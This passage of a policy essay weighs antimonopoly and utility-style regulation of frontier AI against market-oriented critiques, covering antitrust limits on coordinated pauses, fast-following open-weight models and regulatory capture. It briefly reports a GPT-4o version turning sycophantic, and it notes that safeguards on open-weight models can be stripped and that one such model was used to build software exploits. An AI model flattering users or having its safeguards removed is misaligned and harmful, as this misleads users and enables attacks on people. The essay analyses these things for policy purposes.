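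Interoperability would make it easier for customers to leave an established developer, which would help challengers and increase commercial pressure on all developers. A common software interface could let inspectors run the same tests on every model. But easier movement between clouds might help a developer split a large training run among several providers and stay below a reporting threshold. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest mandatory federated learning, in which competing firms improve one shared model while each keeps its own data. That could increase competition among applications while reducing the number of separate models.

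A public frontier lab would add another developer and another set of model weights to protect. But officials would learn firsthand how such models work, which should make them better at inspecting private ones. They would also be judging their own lab's competitors, so the regulator should be a separate agency.

### Few firms under close regulation

Utility law has often accepted a few firms, or even one, and regulated them closely. Defenders of large technology companies sometimes cite Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, as proof that monopoly helps innovation. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which had to meet public-service duties at regulated rates and funded Bell Labs from its regulated profits. They acknowledge in a footnote that others, including law professor Tim Wu, think competition would have produced more innovation and prefer to break such companies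 up.

The example allows for a compromise that neither of Sitaraman's papers spells out. Congress could permit three frontier developers, cap their profits, require them to serve customers fairly and make them spend a fixed share of revenue on safety research. A profit cap would also reduce the reward for finishing first. This resembles lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer loses less when a rival wins. In that model, lower enmity makes teams more careful.

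Narechania and Sitaraman list avoiding "destructive competition" among the traditional purposes of utility law, meaning rivalry so intense that firms cannot cover their costs and let their service decline. Labs that neglect safety as they race each other pose a similar problem, and older utility laws often dealt with destructive competition by limiting entry. A follower of Sitaraman could support having only a few labs without abandoning this tradition, provided the labs accepted strict duties in exchange. This would depend heavily on a regulator that the labs could not capture.

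### When a developer refuses a customer

Both of Sitaraman's papers propose extending nondiscrimination rules to AI models. These rules would stop some abuses, but if Congress wrote them carelessly, they would also stop a useful safety measure. Two decisions by Anthropic illustrate the difference between such abuses and the safety measure.

When Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, its stated reason was that OpenAI might buy the company. Nobody suggested that Windsurf's programmers would misuse Claude. A nondiscrimination rule is meant to prevent this kind of refusal. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of a single model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.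 A rule that required Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone who could pay would defeat the purpose of having two versions.

Narechania and Sitaraman write that most platforms must be open to all comers "with limited exceptions". They cite Sitaraman's 2023 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Deplatforming*, which argues that the duty to serve was not absolute in American law. Under the common law, for example, a carrier could turn away passengers who would not pay or who endangered others, and could refuse goods too dangerous to carry. Anthropic's limits on Mythos resemble the rule on dangerous goods, while its treatment of Windsurf looks more like a railroad refusing to carry a competitor's coal.

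Harder cases would arise if a company had both safety and competitive motives for refusing access. Suppose a start-up whose security software competes with Anthropic's products applied for access to Mythos and Anthropic refused, citing the danger of misuse. A regulator could require developers to publish their criteria, apply them equally to competitors and give reasons for each refusal. An independent body could hear appeals. It would need staff who understood both the technology and the market, and it would sometimes have to decide quickly.

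Separating models from applications would have prevented the Windsurf dispute, because Anthropic could not have owned Claude Code and OpenAI could not have bid for Windsurf. Customers for Mythos would still need to be screened.

### Cooperation between labs

If the main danger is racing, developers could agree to slow down without merging or leaving the market, but antitrust law complicates this. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output "per se", without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

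Felstead thinks most joint safety work would survive a challenge, including sharing reports of accidents and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. An agreement to pause development is riskier, and the risk depends on its form:

- A developer that pauses entirely on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little risk.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause together when one model fails a safety test run a considerable risk, because a court could treat the contract as a restriction of output.
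- Developers could instead each sign with the same outside auditor and promise to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. This might still count as coordination, but independent tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead adds that even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it might become an unlawful agreement once the two sides worked out the terms. Companies may also avoid lawful cooperation because they cannot be sure how officials or courts will treat it.

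Concentration makes this worse. Guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000 protected some joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. A joint project that included most of a handful of frontier labs would have difficulty meeting that condition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, and accepted comments until May 21, according to the FTC (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

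AI companies meanwhile asked for more than guidance. In September Amodei called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he called this his personal opinion. Some senators tried to put an exemption into the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

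Antitrust specialists were also wary. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as prompt replies to companies that ask whether a particular plan is lawful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets officials weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against an engineers' society that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for the public. If this reading is right, even the rule of reason would do little to protect an agreement whose only benefit is safety.

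Guidance would also not stop private plaintiffs from suing, as Felstead points out. A pause required by law would avoid this problem and fit Sitaraman and Narechania's preference for rules set in advance. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

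## Market-oriented criticism and the dispute over regulatory capture

The case for antimonopoly rules assumes that, without them, a few firms will keep or increase their hold on the AI industry. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, dispute this for AI models. They reply mainly to Narechania and Sitaraman, whose call to regulate now is, in their view, the clearest of its kind. Goldstein and Salib both have positions with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, but their argument in the paper is economic.

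### The natural-monopoly test

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that C(Q₁ + Q₂) is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), however two firms divide the total. High fixed costs and low costs per unit often create a natural monopoly, because a second firm has to pay the fixed costs again. For AI, training a model is the fixed cost and answering each query is the cost per unit.

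Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and customers want 10 billion answers that cost one cent each to produce. The answers cost $100 million in total whoever supplies them, so one firm would spend $1.1 billion, while two firms that each train a model would spend $2.1 billion between them. A newcomer might also never recover its training costs, because a price war could push the price down to one cent per answer.

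If a follower can train a similar model some months later for $50 million, the two firms together spend $1.15 billion. One firm would still be cheaper, so the market still passes the strict test, but the barrier that kept others out has mostly gone. Goldstein and Salib concede that the second investment is waste. They compare it to a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A second line would still duplicate the first, but the waste would soon be trivial. This part of their argument supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, that a natural monopoly in models would not let its owner charge monopoly prices for long.

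They also doubt that one firm could serve everyone best. Some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and many will pay for both. Training costs are small enough relative to demand that the market can support several training runs. By their rough figures, OpenAI spent about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to answer users, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

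The industry's record is further evidence for their view. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. During 2025, OpenAI's price per million input tokens (fragments of words) fell from $10 for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Two start-ups also overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had money, data centers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models.

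### Fast following

Fast following means matching a leading model some months later at a fraction of its cost. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why it works. First, better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, by half every eight months according to an estimate they cite. Second, returns to computing power diminish steeply. In a hypothetical case where ten times the computing power cuts a model's errors by 10 percent, a developer that uses a tenth as much as the leader gets a model with only about 11 percent more errors.

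Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much stronger model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

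Still, they exaggerate when they write that a model "just as good" is cheap six months later. If costs halve every eight months, waiting six months saves only about 40 percent. To spend a twentieth as much as the leader, a follower must accept a somewhat weaker model, find better methods of its own, or borrow from the leader, for instance by training on its model's answers.

Many followers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so these models offer a way to check the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the leading models on average, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January, scored 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities, against 150 for GPT-5, released less than six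 months earlier. Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, imply that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the computing power.

Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

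These results broadly support Goldstein and Salib's six-month figure, although the lag shows no sign of closing. They also understate the lead of any lab that has a stronger model it hasn't released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. That makes the followers serious competitors, but customers were evidently still willing to pay a great deal for a lead of a few months.

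### User data

Narechania's other reason to expect monopoly was that a popular model gains an advantage from its users' data. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage stopped mattering much when developers turned to reinforcement learning. A developer gives a model hard problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics problems, and lets it make many attempts. Training then makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Progress depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments, and hardly at all on the number of customers.

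Too much user feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that it was trained too heavily on users' preferences. They concede that user data might matter again if models had to learn physical trades, such as electrical work, by watching and directing people on the job.

The change removes one advantage of established companies but strengthens another, their access to computing power. Millions of attempts at hard problems require a lot of it, and a newcomer usually has to rent it from a cloud company.

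### Market power as a reward for innovation

Even if AI became a monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise the government to do "nothing, at least for now." They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In this account, firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they cannot profit from success. Patents rest on the same idea, since they give an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for the invention. Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be near this level of competition, because about four leaders can earn high profits for a few months before followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to innovate again.

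Goldstein and Salib consider utility-style regulation especially harmful. As they describe it, the government accepts a single dominant firm and controls its prices and quality. To do so, officials would have to judge which technical path was best, which Goldstein and Salib think not even the leading experts can do. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

This is a good argument against price and quality controls on models, but it does not apply to most of what Narechania and Sitaraman propose. Structural separation, equal access and interoperability are meant to increase competition. Goldstein and Salib have "less to say" about such measures, and accept that they are compatible with their analysis. They doubt that a public AI developer would achieve much, because private investment is already enormous and, like Lockwood, they think the government would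 have to match private pay. But they would support a state-run lab with a specific goal that the market neglects.

Both sides appeal to innovation, but Goldstein and Salib want to reward the developers of the best models, while Narechania and Sitaraman worry about the firms that build on those models and on the cloud services that run them. They cite economic research on "kill zones", markets in which investors refuse to fund start-ups because a dominant platform would probably crush them. A government could limit how a cloud company treats its customers and still leave model developers free to profit from a breakthrough.

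The International Center for Law and Economics, a research center skeptical of antitrust intervention, raises an objection that does apply to separation. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on its blog Truth on the Market, describes an industry full of rivals and warns against restricting the big technology companies before anyone has shown harm. It suggests that these companies' investments and partnerships may be the best check on OpenAI, the most visible leader in consumer AI. By this reasoning, making Google choose between its cloud business and its model developer could weaken one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

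### The layers that the essay sets aside

The best reply to Goldstein and Salib is that they leave out the parts of the AI stack where the antimonopoly case is strongest. Their essay covers only general-purpose models. They set aside chips and cloud computing as older markets that others have written about at length, and they acknowledge that this excludes vertical integration. In a footnote, they agree that the chip and cloud markets look "substantially more" concentrated than the market for models.

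Even a follower that can train its models cheaply has to get its computing power from companies that may favor their own developers. Narechania and Sitaraman made a similar point about open-source software in 2024. Other companies copied Firefox's innovations into their own products, and Firefox now trails the browsers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Goldstein and Salib answer that vertical integration can also help competition, since Google's own AI chips challenge Nvidia.

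The omission also affects what they can say about inequality. They imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit, so most of the gains go to the rest of society. They call this possible, not likely, and admit that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, possibly ASML or TSMC, could take the gains instead.

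### What fast following means for safety

Goldstein and Salib's advice to do nothing applies only to market power. They want governments to regulate AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons, assist cyberattacks or escape human control. They are "very sympathetic" to the argument for slowing AI to give society time to reduce existential risk, but set it aside as separate from the question of market power.

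The two questions are harder to separate than market-oriented critics suggest. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the fierce competition that these critics praise for producing innovation gives developers a reason to neglect safety. And if fast following holds, limiting the number of leading labs does not prevent others from soon having similar AI models.

If Congress licensed only three frontier developers and open-weight developers stayed four to ten months behind them, people anywhere could download a model with roughly the same capabilities within a year. They could also strip out its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes in a report on British government tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before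 users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

A limit on leading labs could still allow a few months to repair software or prepare other defenses. That time might be longer if followers depend on the leaders' methods and outputs, because slowing the leaders would also slow the followers. But the benefit would last only until the followers caught up, and many of them are Chinese companies that an American license would not bind.

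Computing thresholds have a similar weakness. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6 percent of the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. A threshold low enough to include such models would cover many more developers, some of them small. Market-oriented critics fear that rules this broad would protect the largest companies.

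### Two fears of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. The outcome can be a rule that is too weak, the absence of a rule, or a rule that keeps newcomers out. Under this definition, a rule can benefit a company without being captured, and lobbying that improves a rule is not capture.

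Narechania and Sitaraman mostly fear weak rules. Powerful companies lobby on taxes and labor law as well as on the rules for their own industry, and they gain strength while governments wait. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to act, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to stop them. They conclude that governments should act early. Fast following answers only part of this concern, because a company can still lobby after it loses its technical lead.

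Anthropic's argument for waiting to support binding rules reflects the same dilemma. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers, so the company at first supported only transparency rules. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed requiring outside testing for models above a computing threshold and letting the government block those that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

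Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made that accusation the next month in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person start-up could not handle the compliance work, and that customers who lost access to open models would have to buy from a company like Anthropic. He compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market.

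The start-up is a weak example, because few ten-person firms train models above a frontier threshold. But the objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million (another invented figure), they add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse a release. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

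None of this shows that the proposal would harm the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine the rules closely, but rules can benefit both a company and the public. Amodei's proposal also includes protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has told the House Judiciary Committee that complicated rules burden "Little Tech" most. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits him with observing that leading AI companies often write the rules that govern them, because lawmakers lack expertise and turn to the industry for it. He also opposes licensing for reasons unrelated to capture. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he says that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance and doubts that China would adopt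 the same rules.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a related complaint about Amodei's plan. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI," after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Even without regulatory capture, delays would hurt a small company with little cash more than a large one.

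Some market-oriented writers agree with Sitaraman about concentration. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that a protected market serves the public badly whether dominant firms or regulators built the protection. His example is the telegraph. In the 1880s, when Western Union dominated the American market, sending ten words cost 38 cents, while sending twenty words in England cost 25 cents. Frazier also thinks officials and executives collude more easily when there are few companies.

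### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies influence American rules for general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews, one with a group. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and other civil society organizations, and some were European.

The channel interviewees mentioned most often was agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers regard as the problem. It came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies warn that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or direct attention to technical details they know better than anyone else. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies shape research through money or access to computing power, and nine covered information management, such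 as withholding facts about how a model was trained.

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed how companies might use regulation against competitors. One said that the fear of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. Another thought AI companies were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because their products had not yet succeeded commercially. That second reason is less convincing now, given Anthropic's revenue in 2026, and fast following weakens the first.

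The study therefore supports Narechania and Sitaraman's fear more than Miller's, but it cannot settle the dispute. Its sample was small and nonrandom, and included no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. It recorded experts' beliefs before the United States had any such rules to enforce. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured yet, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that it had.

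It also gives a reason to doubt that having more labs would prevent capture, since many labs lobbying together could weaken a safety law as effectively as a few. Trade associations let many companies lobby jointly, usually against any rules for general-purpose AI, and policymakers may mistake their position for an industry-wide consensus.

### Which safeguards would help

People who fear weak rules want regulators who don't need the industry's help. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, research funding from outside the industry, stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, and a chance for other groups to comment before officials draft a law. Companies should have to report information that regulators can check. Most of the experts thought that disclosing lobbying would not be enough alone.

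Those who fear that rules protect incumbents want to give regulators less discretion. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) favors leaving some questions, such as whether copyright law permits AI training, to courts, which it considers less exposed to capture than legislatures or agencies. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer agencies, partly because judges lack expertise in new technology and the public can comment on agency rules. Courts may well be harder to lobby, but they usually act after someone has suffered harm, which makes them a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

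The two diagnoses conflict most directly over exemptions. Some of the experts said industry had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by pushing to raise its computing thresholds and widen its open-source exemption. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who cofounded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. But a critic like Miller might see the same exemption as protecting competition, because Mistral was a challenger to the American leaders. Whether the exemption is justified depends on what the exempt models can do, and Epoch's work with GLM 5.3 suggests that some open models are too capable to leave untested.

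A government could reduce this conflict by paying for the tests. Small developers would then face the same standard as large ones without having to pay for testing. This would also help with a weakness in Amodei's plan, which would let licensed private organizations do the testing. Wei and colleagues warn that auditors can lose their independence, and an auditor who relies on a lab for income has a reason to be lenient.

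Public computing power appeals to people on both sides. Narechania and Sitaraman support it, one expert in the interview study considered it a significant remedy for capture, and Frazier wants it for researchers and start-ups. But he admits that loss of control and theft of model weights may become more likely with many labs at the frontier.
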